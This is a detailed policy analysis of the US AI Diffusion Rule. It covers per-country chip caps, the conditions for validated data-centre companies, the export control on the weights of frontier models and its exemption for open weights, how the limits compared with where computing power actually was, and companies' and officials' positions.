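Suppose an American cloud company with universal status owns 1,000,000 H100 equivalents, or about 15.8 billion TPP. It must keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It can place up to 250,000 in the second tier, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would need at least four second-tier countries to use the full amount. If it placed all 250,000 there, it could put the remaining 250,000 in other first-tier countries.

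This company could therefore hold 20,000 more chips in one second-tier country than the basic allocation that all ordinary licence applicants there had to share. It could hold more as it grew, but once it reached the 7% limit in, say, Brazil, it would have to add about 13 chips in other countries for each further chip there. To have 100,000 chips in Brazil, it would need about 1.43 million in total.

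A French company of the same size would have the same second-tier limits of 250,000 chips altogether and 70,000 per country. It would have to keep 750,000 chips in the first tier, but it could put all of them in the United States and none in France. BIS reserved a share of American companies' computing power for the United States but gave no other first-tier country the same protection.

Universal status was worth much less to a smaller company. With 100,000 chips in total, the French company could have placed only 7,000 in any one second-tier country. A company needed about 714,000 chips before its 7% limit exceeded the basic country allocation, and almost 4.6 million to match the 320,000 that national status would allow in 2027. A first-tier company could apply for national status instead. If it held both, the chips it placed under national status would apparently still have counted towards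 its 7% limit, because the percentages covered all the chips it owned.

A Polish company without a first-tier parent could not get universal status, however large it was. Without national status, it could buy 1,700 chips a year under the low-volume exception and compete with every other applicant in the country for Poland's 50,000 chips. With national status, it could have 40,000 chips in Poland in early 2025 and 320,000 in 2027. To own a million chips in 2027, it would need national status in at least four countries. At the end of 2025, when the limit was 100,000 per country, it would have needed ten.

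The per-country limit on companies with national status also applied in first-tier countries, so building in France would not have given the Polish company a higher limit. The United States was probably an exception, because the licence requirement covered exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, but not sales inside the United States. A second-tier company that wanted one very large cluster therefore faced the fewest obstacles in the United States, where US authorities could inspect the cluster.

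On paper, the Polish company could have installed more than four times as many chips in Poland in 2027 as the American company with a million chips could under universal status. That weakens the claim that BIS simply reserved second-tier markets for American cloud companies. But the Polish company needed BIS to approve each country separately, possibly after a diplomatic agreement, while the American company could enter many countries with one approval and build as little as it wanted in each.

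Because BIS did not count validated companies' chips toward a country's allocation, it set no ceiling on a second-tier country's total. In 2027, for example, Poland could have had 50,000 chips under ordinary licences, 640,000 belonging to two companies with national status and 210,000 belonging to three American companies with a million chips each worldwide. The total of 900,000, excluding small orders, is 18 times the basic allocation. All but the 50,000 would have belonged to companies that had accepted BIS's conditions.

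### The conditions of validated status

BIS set out 19 paragraphs of conditions for validated companies, which are reproduced in AGORA. Nearly all of them applied to both national and universal status. The conditions covered training, the storage of model weights, security, links with China, human rights and reporting.

Data centres had to meet the controls of FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for cloud services that handle its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a response within 15 minutes. Companies needed procedures to prevent "seizure of chips", which suggests that BIS was thinking of host governments as well as thieves. Companies also had to protect chips in transit and report any theft or loss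 within 30 days.

Applicants for national status had to show that they could check whether chips had left the approved country. BIS suggested measuring "ping times", the time a chip takes to answer a signal from a nearby secure server. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves the chip is close. BIS did not ask universal applicants for this, perhaps because they could move chips between countries after giving notice.

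Other conditions were meant to remove links with Macau and the embargoed countries, in practice mostly China. A company had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from firms based there. It also had to stop depending on equipment and services that the US telecoms regulator lists as security risks, including products from Huawei and ZTE. It could have no ties, including joint research, to certain foreign military and intelligence bodies, and it had to report joint ventures and most shareholdings involving the embargoed countries. Even non-American companies had to follow the American rules on investing in Chinese technology.

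The conditions also covered staff. Nobody who had worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of an embargoed country could have unescorted access to the data centre. Former employees of companies based in those countries needed additional checks. A second-tier company that had bought Chinese networking equipment and hired engineers from Chinese firms would have had to change much of its business to qualify, far more than an American cloud company would.

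The human-rights terms were broad. A company needed a record of respecting human rights or a credible plan for doing so. It also had to ensure that nobody used the chips for censorship, arbitrary or unlawful surveillance, abusive genetic collection or the repression of democracy. BIS gave no test for deciding when surveillance was unlawful or a use was repressive. Preventing smuggling does not easily explain these terms, since a government can abuse chips that never leave the country. The terms fit the preamble's concern about mass surveillance, but they also gave BIS wide discretion over which governments a data-centre company could serve.

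Twice a year, each validated company had to report how many chips it had, of what types and in which facilities. It had to keep records for five years and allow BIS to inspect them and its sites. A company with national status also had to list its current customers, but a universal company did not. BIS would therefore have known more about who used a Polish company's data centres in Poland than about who used an American company's data centres there.

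If a company broke the conditions, BIS could withdraw its status in one country or worldwide. If the United States or the host country ended an arrangement between them, BIS could also withdraw national status in that country and stop universal companies from operating there. The enforcement paragraph provides for refusing further chips and for other penalties under US law, but not for removing chips already installed. BIS's main leverage over a validated company would have been the company's need for the next generation of chips.

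## Who could hold, train and use the most capable models

The chip limits restricted what a company could build. BIS also imposed the first American export control on model weights, which applied to models trained on the largest clusters. This control and the conditions for validated companies determined who outside the United States could keep a copy of a leading closed model, who could train one, and who could only use one that somebody else ran.

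### Classification 4E091

BIS created the code 4E091 on the Commerce Control List for the parameters of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Parameters are the weights and any other values the model learns in training. Operations are the arithmetic steps in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of data, and in any later training such as fine-tuning, but not in collecting and sorting the data.

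BIS gave an example of how to count training operations. In a simple network layer with N parameters, each item of training data takes 2N operations in the forward pass and 4N in the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. Training on D items therefore takes 6 × N × D operations. As a rough estimate, a whole language model with a trillion parameters would reach 10²⁶ operations after training on about 17 trillion tokens, or fragments of words.

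BIS called the number of training operations a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It did not control smaller models because developers already stored them around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so a control would not have worked. According to BIS, government experts agreed that models trained with 10²⁶ operations would significantly lower the barriers to dangerous activities. BIS did not explain why it expected this change at 10²⁶ operations rather than at half or double that number.

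A developer might try to stay under the threshold by training a small model on text generated by a larger one, which passes on some of the larger model's ability with relatively little computation. Under BIS's counting rule, if more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were unpublished too, the developer also had to add the operations spent training it. If a company trained a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, mostly on unpublished output from a closed model trained with 9 × 10²⁵, the new model would count as at least 1.1 × 10²⁶ and need a licence, although neither model reached the threshold separately.

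### Published weights and the moving threshold

BIS did not control open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It noted that small research groups use these models to study safety and defences against cyberattacks, and that small companies have built many of the best translation tools from them. The same exemption appears in the conditions for validated companies, where the text in AGORA rules out any reading that would prevent "intentional publication" of weights, data or code. An American developer could therefore have published its weights worldwide, including in Beijing, without a licence, but would have needed one to give the same weights only to a bank in Lisbon. BIS would have reviewed that application with a presumption of refusal.

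Companies could also adapt a published model without making it subject to export controls, as long as the extra training stayed within an allowance. The control list set the allowance at 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the benchmark figure BIS used to adjust the main threshold, whichever was higher. (The preamble gives 2 × 10²⁵, apparently by mistake.)

BIS exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most capable open-weight model. To find that number, an exporter had to identify the most capable open-weight model using a combination of widely used benchmarks, then estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable one with the most efficient published methods. If the estimate was 3 × 10²⁶, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ needed no licence. The original threshold of 10²⁶ still applied if the estimate was lower than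 that.

BIS specified that the threshold could rise but not fall, even though better training methods would over time reduce the number of operations needed to match a given model. BIS also did not require the best published model to be American, so a Chinese developer could have raised the American threshold by publishing a strong model. That would have let American companies export closed models of about the same size.

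BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. But its test compared the number of training operations, which is only loosely related to capability. A closed developer with secret, more efficient methods could train a model well ahead of the best open one while using fewer operations than published methods would need to match the open one. The rule would not have controlled that model, even though thieves would want it.

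Exporters could classify their own models using any published guidance from BIS or any published technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. Otherwise they could ask BIS to decide. BIS did not name the benchmarks or say how to combine them, so two exporters could have reached different thresholds in good faith.

### Who could hold the weights

BIS required a licence to send controlled weights anywhere in the world, and it would presume denial if the recipient or its ultimate parent had its headquarters outside the first tier. The preamble is inconsistent about first-tier recipients. In one passage BIS would presume denial for every application, but in another it would presume approval for first-tier countries. The inconsistency would have mattered little, because most first-tier companies could use an exception.

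Under this exception, a company headquartered in the first tier could receive weights without a licence in any country except Macau and the embargoed ones. It had to store them in a facility that met the security standards for validated data centres, but the facility did not need to be validated. The first-tier exception for chips required the buyer to be both located and headquartered in the first tier, while the exception for weights required only the headquarters to be there. An American company could therefore have kept its best model on a server in Warsaw or Mumbai.

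Some of the security standards applied specifically to model weights. Companies had to store the weights on devices that held no other organisation's data, and limit how fast data could leave through every connection to those devices. If a thief could extract the whole model through a connection within six months, the company could offer only a narrow, closely reviewed interface. The standard would have covered quite slow connections, because a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter takes up a terabyte, which someone could copy in six months at only about 64 kilobytes a second.

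American export law also treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. BIS waived the licence requirement for permanent employees of any nationality at companies headquartered in the first tier. An Indian engineer at a Californian laboratory could therefore have worked with weights that the laboratory could not send to an Indian company. The waiver would not have covered a visiting Indian researcher.

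The Lisbon bank could still have used the model. An American cloud company could have stored the weights in a secure data centre in Portugal and run the model there for the bank, as long as the bank never received the weights. This mattered to BIS because developers build in safeguards to stop models helping with, for example, chemical weapons, and people who have the weights can remove those safeguards more easily. The cloud company would also have been able to charge the bank, monitor its use and cut it off.

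### Who could train a model

Validated companies, their parents and their subsidiaries could not do any part of a controlled model's training outside the first tier without BIS's permission. They also could not rent out computing power for training such a model to a customer headquartered outside the first tier, wherever the chips were. For example, a validated American cloud company could not have rented computing power in Virginia to an Indian customer to train one.

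The rule allowed companies to fine-tune a controlled model outside the first tier if this took no more than 25% of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, a company could have used 10²⁶ for fine-tuning, as many as the smallest controlled model took in total. BIS probably wanted to let companies adapt models for local languages and industries, but a limit this high would have allowed much more than that.

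Buyers using the first-tier exception for chips signed a certificate with a similar restriction on renting. The certificate ruled out customers whose ultimate parent was outside the first tier, but the condition for validated companies mentioned only the customer's own headquarters. A validated cloud company could perhaps have trained a controlled model for an Indian company's American subsidiary if the subsidiary had its own head office in the United States.

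BIS dealt with that case by warning cloud providers. Export regulators publish "red flags", signs that should make a seller ask more questions before going ahead. In a new one, number 28, BIS warned that if a provider helped to train a controlled model for a company that was headquartered outside the first tier, or whose ultimate parent was, the customer might well export the weights. If the customer did so without a licence, the provider would have "aided and abetted" the violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

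The law firm Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) describes the warning as help for American providers that train models for the American subsidiaries of foreign companies. BIS gave the same example in its preamble, although the warning's wording covers more customers. The example shows why BIS chose a warning, because a subsidiary that receives a model inside the United States has not exported anything but could later send the file to its parent.

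The ban on training outside the first tier applied to validated companies. BIS did not write the same ban for second-tier companies that bought chips under ordinary licences, though it could have attached conditions to each licence. The chip limits did not rule out such training either. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At 40% of that speed in practice, 50,000 H100s, the basic allocation for a whole second-tier country, can complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about two months. With the 1,700 chips a year that a buyer could get without a licence, the same run would take more than four and a half years.

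BIS wrote that the country allocation would let companies develop "any AI models short of the frontier". That is consistent with the size of the allocation only if BIS expected the frontier to move well beyond 10²⁶ operations by 2027, or expected many buyers to share each allocation. A Polish company that trained a model at the 10²⁶ scale in Poland could have kept it. But the model's weights would have been subject to American export law because the chips used to train it were, so the company would have needed a licence to share them with another Polish company.

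### What remained open to everyone

Most people use advanced AI models through an application or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's or a cloud company's computers. BIS put no new restrictions on either. It also let validated companies rent out chips for inference, which means running a trained model.

In the conditions for validated companies, BIS added that API access and rented inference "would only become prohibited if equivalent restrictions are put in place" for US-based computing. A data centre in Poland would not have had to turn away customers whom a data centre in Texas could serve, so companies had some protection against losing business by building abroad. BIS could have changed the condition with a new regulation, however. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign use of models from Anthropic,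 an American developer.

The table shows how the rule would have treated each activity for models above the threshold.

| Activity | First-tier company | Second-tier company | Third-tier company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a model through an API | No new limit | No new limit | No new limit, but validated companies could not support military or intelligence bodies |
| Renting chips to run a model | No new limit | No new limit | Same as for an API |
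| Receiving the weights of a closed model | No licence needed outside the third tier if storage was secure | Licence needed, denial presumed | Licence needed, denial presumed |
| Training on a validated company's rented chips | Allowed in the first tier | Needed BIS's permission | Needed BIS's permission |
| Training on its own chips | Allowed in the first tier; elsewhere a validated company needed permission | Within the chip limits; a validated company needed permission outside the first tier | Denial presumed for the chips |

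People almost everywhere could use the most capable models. First-tier companies could hold the weights in roughly 170 countries, but those with validated status could train the models in only 19 places. As the conditions were worded, though, some companies could have trained a model more freely than they could have received one. For example, a Polish company with national status in France could have trained a controlled model on its own chips there, but no one could have sent it a similar model without a licence.

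BIS described the purpose of this arrangement as "staged" diffusion, which would give governments and developers time to study each generation of models and work out safeguards before the weights spread around the world. The moving threshold determined how long weights would be delayed, since a closed model would generally have become free to export once open-weight models had caught up with it.

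### Capability gained at the time of use

A threshold based on training operations misses improvements that come from using more computing power when the model answers. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply, and the same weights can give better answers if the user pays for more computation. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Caputo (2025) argues that laws built around the scale of pre-training could lose their effectiveness for this reason. His examples include President Biden's executive order on AI, which also used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act, which uses 10²⁵.

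Caputo's case rests partly on reports that the largest training runs had disappointed leading companies and on a possible shortage of text. He cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text and reports that leading models seemed to use about 15 trillion. He acknowledges that other researchers disputed the slowdown, but the objection to 4E091 does not depend on it. If a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations can match a larger one by using more computation to answer, a company could have exported the smaller model's weights freely even while training runs kept growing.

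BIS had covered part of this problem by counting all later training, including the training that teaches a model to reason. Only the computation during use fell outside the count. BIS also conceded in the preamble that the number of operations was an imperfect measure. It claimed only that more operations bring better performance "given a fixed model architecture", and it promised to consider better measures as they became available. This is a reasonable defence of a first attempt, but the gap stays open until BIS finds a better measure.

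The chip limits offered a better answer, because models need chips to reason at length and BIS counted chips regardless of their use. Someone who stole a model just below the threshold would still have needed many chips to run it at its best on a large scale, but could have rented them, since BIS did not restrict rented inference. The chip limits would therefore have done more to hold back a country that wanted its own computing power than a small group that needed it for a few weeks.

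Reasoning models also make the moving threshold harder to calculate. An exporter had to compare models by their benchmark scores, but a reasoning model's score depends on how much computation the tester allows, and BIS set no limit. Allowing more computation would raise an open reasoning model's score, which would raise the number of operations that a closed model could use in training and still be exempt.

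### Open weights as a gap in the control

BIS argued for strict treatment of model weights because a terrorist organisation with the weights of an advanced model could gain permanent access to everything the model can do, and because one leak would be hard to contain. Both reasons apply at least as well to weights that anyone can copy from the internet, so they are also arguments against exempting published weights.

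BIS answered that the danger was not yet serious. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it judged the best open models less capable than the best closed ones, partly because closed developers had better secret methods. It concluded that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now" and said the government would keep watching. The exemption would not have ended automatically if those facts changed, so BIS would have needed another regulation to remove it.

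The control therefore depended on the choices of a few developers. If one of them had published the weights of a model trained with 10²⁷ operations, BIS could not have used 4E091 to stop it, and the threshold would have risen for closed models too. Most closed developers had a strong commercial reason not to publish, because their weights were among their most valuable property. A developer that earned its money another way, or had government backing, might have decided differently.

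The seriousness of this weakness depends on what BIS wanted the control to do. The control was poorly designed for preventing anyone from getting help with biological weapons, because it would have relaxed as dangerous models became easier to download. A fixed capability threshold for both open and closed models would have suited that aim better, but it would have heavily burdened researchers and small companies. The design makes more sense as a way to delay the spread of the most advanced closed models while they were ahead, although BIS also had a simpler reason for it, which is that controlling a model achieves little once anyone can download one as good.

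## How the limits compared with where AI computing power was

A cap on chips restrains a country only if companies there want to buy more than the cap allows. In early 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the AI computing power that researchers could locate, and most second-tier countries had far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips. A few, mainly in Southeast Asia and the Gulf, planned for many times that number.

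### Where the chips were in 2025

The most detailed public count from the time is in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* by Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025). They searched company announcements, published rankings and records of AI models for clusters that opened with at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading cluster. Because they found only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity, they suggest that each country's true total is probably five to ten times what they recorded.

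| Place | Recorded H100 equivalents, March 2025 | Likely true total | One 50,000-chip allocation as a share of that total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 850,000 | 4.3 to 8.5 million | About 1% |
| China | 110,000 | 550,000 to 1.1 million | 5% to 9% |
| European Union | 50,000 | 250,000 to 500,000 | 10% to 20% |

The United States had about 75% of total performance, China 15% and the EU a little under 5%. Britain, Japan, Canada and every second-tier country outside the EU shared the remaining 5% or so.

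Pilz and colleagues captured about half of Meta's computing power and none of Apple's. They also missed much of Google's, because Google keeps its own chips in-house and publishes little about them. They consider the country shares roughly right after checking them against other reports, but one missing data centre could completely change the result for a small country. Their H100 equivalent also differs slightly from the legal one. A chip that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic gets about half the score it would get under the TPP formula, so their total for China is probably lower than BIS's would have been.

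Harithas uses industry data on data-centre capacity and puts the American share lower, at just over 50%, with more than 75% in the first tier as a whole. Much of the difference probably comes from counting the capacity of buildings instead of the speed of the chips inside them. The second tier had a small share on either measure.

Several figures published in 2026 still describe the same period. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that the United States and China together have 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, a figure whose footnote leads back to Pilz's data. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) repeats the 90%, citing CNAS. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), puts the American share at almost three-quarters as of May 2025.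 No comparably detailed public count exists for 2026, so nobody can say with confidence how the shares have changed since Commerce stopped enforcing the rule.

Computing power located in one country may also belong to a company from another. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), another CNAS report, found that four American companies have 66% of worldwide sales in the wider cloud market. American companies therefore already owned some of the capacity in second-tier countries.

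### Countries that would never have reached the cap

About 150 second-tier countries could each have licensed the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips, or 7.5 million in total. That is near the top of the range of estimates for all AI computing power in the United States in March 2025, so the cap was a very loose limit on the second tier's total. But a country could not sell or lend its unused allocation, so Malaysia could not have used Paraguay's.

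Most governments could not have afforded the allocation of 50,000 H100s, which Harithas prices at about $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. CNAS tracks 185 "sovereign AI" projects (government-backed efforts to build AI capacity at home) and finds that the ten biggest spenders account for about 90% of the disclosed money. Outside those ten, totals rarely exceed a few hundred million dollars. A country with $300 million could buy 12,000 H100s if it spent nothing on buildings or power. The University of Cape Town has a grant of about $4.2 million for a computing centre to serve African researchers. That would buy perhaps 170 chips, a tenth of what any one buyer could import each year without a licence.

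These comparisons are rough. Some of the disclosed money has only been announced, and the index excludes the United States and China, according to its methods guide, CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026). The index also leaves out purely private investment, but private investors had mostly gone elsewhere too.

Countries in the first tier faced no cap, yet Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known AI chip sites operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea as of mid-2026. Every major reported AI data centre in Europe combined appears to have less computing power than one cluster that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana. In their financial model, the main obstacle is the time it takes to get permits and electricity. A year's delay costs a typical 100-megawatt American site about $550 million, more than doubling its electricity price would. Removing Portugal's cap would therefore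 not have given it a large data centre. Phillips-Robins advised the Commerce Secretary while BIS was writing the rule, so he is not a disinterested judge of it, but this finding does not make the rule look better.

### Countries that had plans above it

The strongest evidence that the caps would have restrained anyone comes from Patel, Nishball and Xie's *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025), written for SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on chips and data centres. They tracked construction site by site and estimated that Malaysia was building about 3 gigawatts of data centres over a few years, as much as Meta used worldwide at the start of 2024. They could see no use for so much capacity in one place except AI. In Brazil, a developer was planning a single 4.75-gigawatt campus.

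Developers describe their sites by power, so comparing these plans with the caps requires converting power into numbers of chips. Colossus, the Memphis data centre of Elon Musk's company xAI, needs about 300 megawatts for 200,000 H100-class chips, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. The table applies that ratio to Malaysia and Brazil. For the Emirates, it uses the 500,000 Nvidia chips a year that Egan reports from the May 2025 agreement, assuming each is a B200, worth about 2.3 H100s. The other three rows show chips in publicly supported computing systems.

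| Country | Known or planned chips | H100 equivalents | Multiple of 50,000 | Multiple of 100,000 | Multiple of 320,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | One planned 4.75-gigawatt campus | 3.2 million | 63 | 32 | 10 |
| Malaysia | 3 gigawatts under construction | 2 million | 40 | 20 | 6 |
| United Arab Emirates | 500,000 chips a year | 1.1 million a year | 23 | 11 | 3.5 |
| India | Government's shared pool, mid-2025 | Roughly 34,000 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
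| Switzerland | Alps, a research supercomputer | 10,750 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Poland | Helios, a research supercomputer | 440 | 0.01 | Under 0.01 | Under 0.01 |

The top three rows are plans, and the Brazilian one may never happen. Patel and colleagues note that announcements like it often meet with scepticism, and they describe the campus as available to anyone who can pay enough. The bottom three rows leave out private data centres, which matter in India because American cloud companies were already expanding there. By mid-2026 India also had 11 sovereign AI projects, more than any other country, according to CNAS (2026). The Swiss and Polish machines arrived before 2025 and would not have counted towards the cap.

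Malaysia is the clearest case of a binding limit. Its basic allocation would have covered one-fortieth of what developers were building. Six companies with national status, each at the 2027 ceiling of 320,000, would have nearly filled the rest, but they would have had to meet BIS's conditions, including those on Chinese equipment. The conditions were a serious problem in Malaysia because, according to SemiAnalysis, Chinese companies such as ByteDance were renting chips from cloud providers abroad. A Malaysian operator that hoped to serve them would have had to give up much of its expected business or stay under the cap.

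The Gulf states are harder to classify. Companies in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia already needed licences, so the exception for small orders loosened the controls on them. The cap mattered to their large projects, but SemiAnalysis expected G42, the main Emirati AI company, to get the approvals it needed and keep growing. Whether the rule was stricter for the Emirates than the old regime would have depended on how readily BIS had been granting licences.

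Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) points to another way round the cap. Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, was too weak to count towards it. A country at its limit could still have bought H20s to run models, though they are poor for training.

### Did the cap shrink over time?

CSIS and SemiAnalysis warned that the cap would become tighter as chips improved. Harithas calculates that 50,000 H100s are equal to about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,200 of its GB300s. A single cloud company could use up a country's whole three-year allocation by building one cluster of 20,000 GB200s, an investment of about $1 billion.

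The arithmetic is right, but "shrink" is misleading because BIS fixed the amount of computing power, and 13,200 GB300s provide as much as 50,000 H100s. A capped country would have fallen behind the leaders while its own models got much better, which is what one would expect from a policy of delaying access to the most advanced AI rather than denying it. The models would have improved because developers keep finding ways to train them with less computation. Egan reports that the computation needed for a given level of ability halves about every eight months. At that pace, by the end of 2027 a cluster of fixed size could train a model that would have needed more than 20 times as much computation in January 2025.

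### The largest single sites

Colossus was the largest known AI site in March 2025, with 200,000 H100 equivalents. The basic country allocation was a quarter of that, and the doubled allocation was half. A company with national status could then have had 40,000 chips in one country, a fifth of Colossus. The company's limit would not have passed 200,000 until the third quarter of 2026, about 16 months after Colossus reached that size.

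Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running 100,000 GB200 chips by December 2025, or about 230,000 H100 equivalents. The company limit would have passed that in the fourth quarter of 2026, about a year later, which is reasonably close to the 12-month lag BIS had aimed for.

The limits also rose at first about as fast as the leading company-owned clusters, whose performance Pilz and colleagues found grew 2.7 times a year. BIS's limit for one company in one country tripled between early 2025 and early 2026, then rose another 2.7 times by early 2027. Until then, second-tier companies with national status would have stayed a roughly constant distance behind. The gap would then have widened because the limit was flat for 2027. If the leading site of any kind kept growing at the 2.5 times a year that Pilz and colleagues measured, it would have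 about 1.25 million H100 equivalents in March 2027, four times the limit.

A company whose largest site was a year behind would not necessarily have been a year behind in models, because between 2019 and 2025 the largest company clusters had about ten times the performance that the largest training runs needed, not counting the experiments beforehand. On that ratio, 40,000 chips would have been enough for the biggest training run of early 2025. But the spare capacity seems to have been running out. xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with an estimated 6.4 × 10²⁶ operations on its 200,000-chip cluster, Egan reports. At 40% of the chips' top speed, that would take the whole cluster about three months, and it would take 40,000 chips well over a year. The limits would therefore have handicapped a second-tier company trying to match the next generation of models.

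### What the companies said

Companies took public positions that mostly followed from where they earned money.

On the day the rule came out, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, called it misguided and argued that it would weaken American competitiveness without making the country safer. Nvidia has about 90% of the market for data-centre AI processors, so any blocked sale would probably have been its own. It had a particular stake in government projects abroad, since it supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects that CNAS tracks. SemiAnalysis doubted that the rule would meaningfully reduce total chip shipments, because building would shift to the first tier and to American companies overseas. That shift would still have hurt Nvidia by making its sales depend more on a few very large buyers, some of which, like Google, design their own chips.

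Oracle, a smaller cloud company than Microsoft, Amazon or Google, objected before the rule was published. Ken Glueck, an executive vice-president, warned that it would shrink the world market for American chip companies by 80%. If he meant sales, the figure contradicts the data, because most of the world's AI capacity was in the first tier, where sales could continue almost without limit. It makes more sense as a share of countries. Oracle also had a clear interest in opposing the rule, since by SemiAnalysis's figures it was far over the limits on how much of its computing power a company could place in the second tier, while its larger rivals were comfortably within most of them.

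Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in January that the company could comply with the rule, but in February he asked the new administration to drop the numerical caps on second-tier countries and keep the security requirements. SemiAnalysis had named Microsoft, Google and Amazon as winners from the rule, which it described as "regulatory capture". But it also calculated that Microsoft's planned investments in Malaysia would take the company to the 7% limit for one country. Smith's proposal would have removed that problem and kept the security standards, which are easier for a company of Microsoft's size to meet. A company can benefit from a rule overall and still lobby against the part that restricts it, so neither the benefit nor the lobbying proves who influenced the text.

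The two AI developers were less hostile. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed keeping three tiers but moving many more countries into the first. It rents most of its computing power and sells access to its models, so it stood to gain from more places to build and more customers. Anthropic supported the rule in April. It wanted BIS to lower the amount that second-tier buyers could import without a licence, and to let countries with strong security obtain more chips. Anthropic does not sell chips, and it depends on Amazon and Google for its computing power, so the caps would have done it little harm. The caps might also have held back potential competitors, although Anthropic argued for the rule on national security grounds.

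By May the objectors had more influence. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described pressure on the administration "especially from U.S. companies eager to open up foreign markets". This pressure is evidence that the caps were more than nominal and would have deprived American companies of sales or sites they expected to have.

### Preserving a distribution

The limits on universal companies are the best evidence that BIS was trying to preserve the existing distribution of computing power. American companies had to keep at least 50% of their AI computing power at home and 75% in the first tier, and the industry figures that Harithas cites are just over both minimums. SemiAnalysis found every major American cloud company well above the 50% minimum and safely above the 75% one for the next few years. The companies could carry on as they were, but could not move most of their capacity to wherever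 electricity was cheapest. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also concluded when the rule came out that the limits would let American companies keep investing abroad while most of the world's computing power stayed in the United States and its closest partners.

Those who thought the rule mattered little and those who thought it did great damage were partly talking about different things. The first group looked at the world's total AI computing power, which the caps would have changed little before 2028. Harithas looked at Malaysia, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which had "staked their AI ambitions on expanded compute access". He also objects to the argument that other countries were never serious contenders, since telling a country it is unlikely to win is different from forbidding it to try.

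The caps were loose in about 140 countries and restrictive in perhaps ten, including those most able to draw large data centres away from the United States. In Carnegie's 2026 model, a data centre in the Emirates takes about 22 months from approval to running chips, compared with 24 in the United States and longer almost everywhere else. The rule would also have changed who owned the chips in those countries, because the easiest way for Malaysia or Brazil to exceed its allocation was to host an American company with universal status. Computing power provided leverage because it was already so unevenly distributed. Lennart Heim, a co-author of the Pilz dataset, described the framework as using computing power as a "strategic leverage point" in a RAND paper excerpted in Longterm Wiki's *RAND Perspectives on AI Safety and Governance*.

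Although the caps never applied, it is still uncertain how much computing power would have moved abroad without the rule. As of June 2026, the government cloud in Abu Dhabi that CNAS lists as operational had just over 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. That is between 9,000 and 15,000 H100 equivalents, well under the 50,000 allocation, even though a year had passed since the agreement for 500,000 chips annually. Projects on that scale take years to build, so the caps might not have limited even the Emirates until near the end of the period they covered.

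## What officials said the rule was for

The Biden administration made most of its public case for the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025. BIS released the text with a press release quoting four officials, and the White House published a fact sheet. That afternoon, President Biden gave his last foreign policy speech at the State Department. Grant reports in *Biden's Parting Shot on AI* that Biden urged the next administration to "carry forward" his AI policies.

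Officials said the rule was meant to prevent misuse and smuggling, keep the United States ahead, share AI's benefits with the world, and build trust with allies. They often gave several of these reasons together. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, for example, said in one sentence that the government had to extend America's lead and make sure that American AI helped people everywhere.

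The officials made all these statements while still in office, so hindsight did not shape them as it can shape memoirs and interviews. They were still advocacy, because the administration had a week left and needed its successor to keep the rule. The incoming administration probably cared more about American industry than about the benefits of AI abroad. That may be why Biden and the White House warned against "offshoring" AI, a word BIS did not use in its press release.

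The same aims appear in other documents from 2024 and 2025. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, an American-sponsored resolution on the benefits of safe AI. In October Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI whose title lists American leadership, the use of AI for national security, and safety, in that order. The day after BIS released the rule, which limited how much companies could build abroad, he signed an order on building AI infrastructure at home (Federal Register, 2025). He called for better security at the laboratories that develop powerful AI and for data centres that would make the United States more competitive.

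The table compares the main claims with provisions of the regulation, which AGORA reproduces.

| Claim | Who made it | Relevant provision | Does the provision support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries should not be able to abuse advanced AI | White House | BIS presumes denial for embargoed countries and for companies they are home to | Yes |
| Advanced models could help non-experts make weapons | BIS | BIS controls closed weights but not published ones | Partly |
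| The rule counters evasion of the chip controls | Sullivan | Any buyer outside the third tier can import 1,700 chips a year without a licence | Partly |
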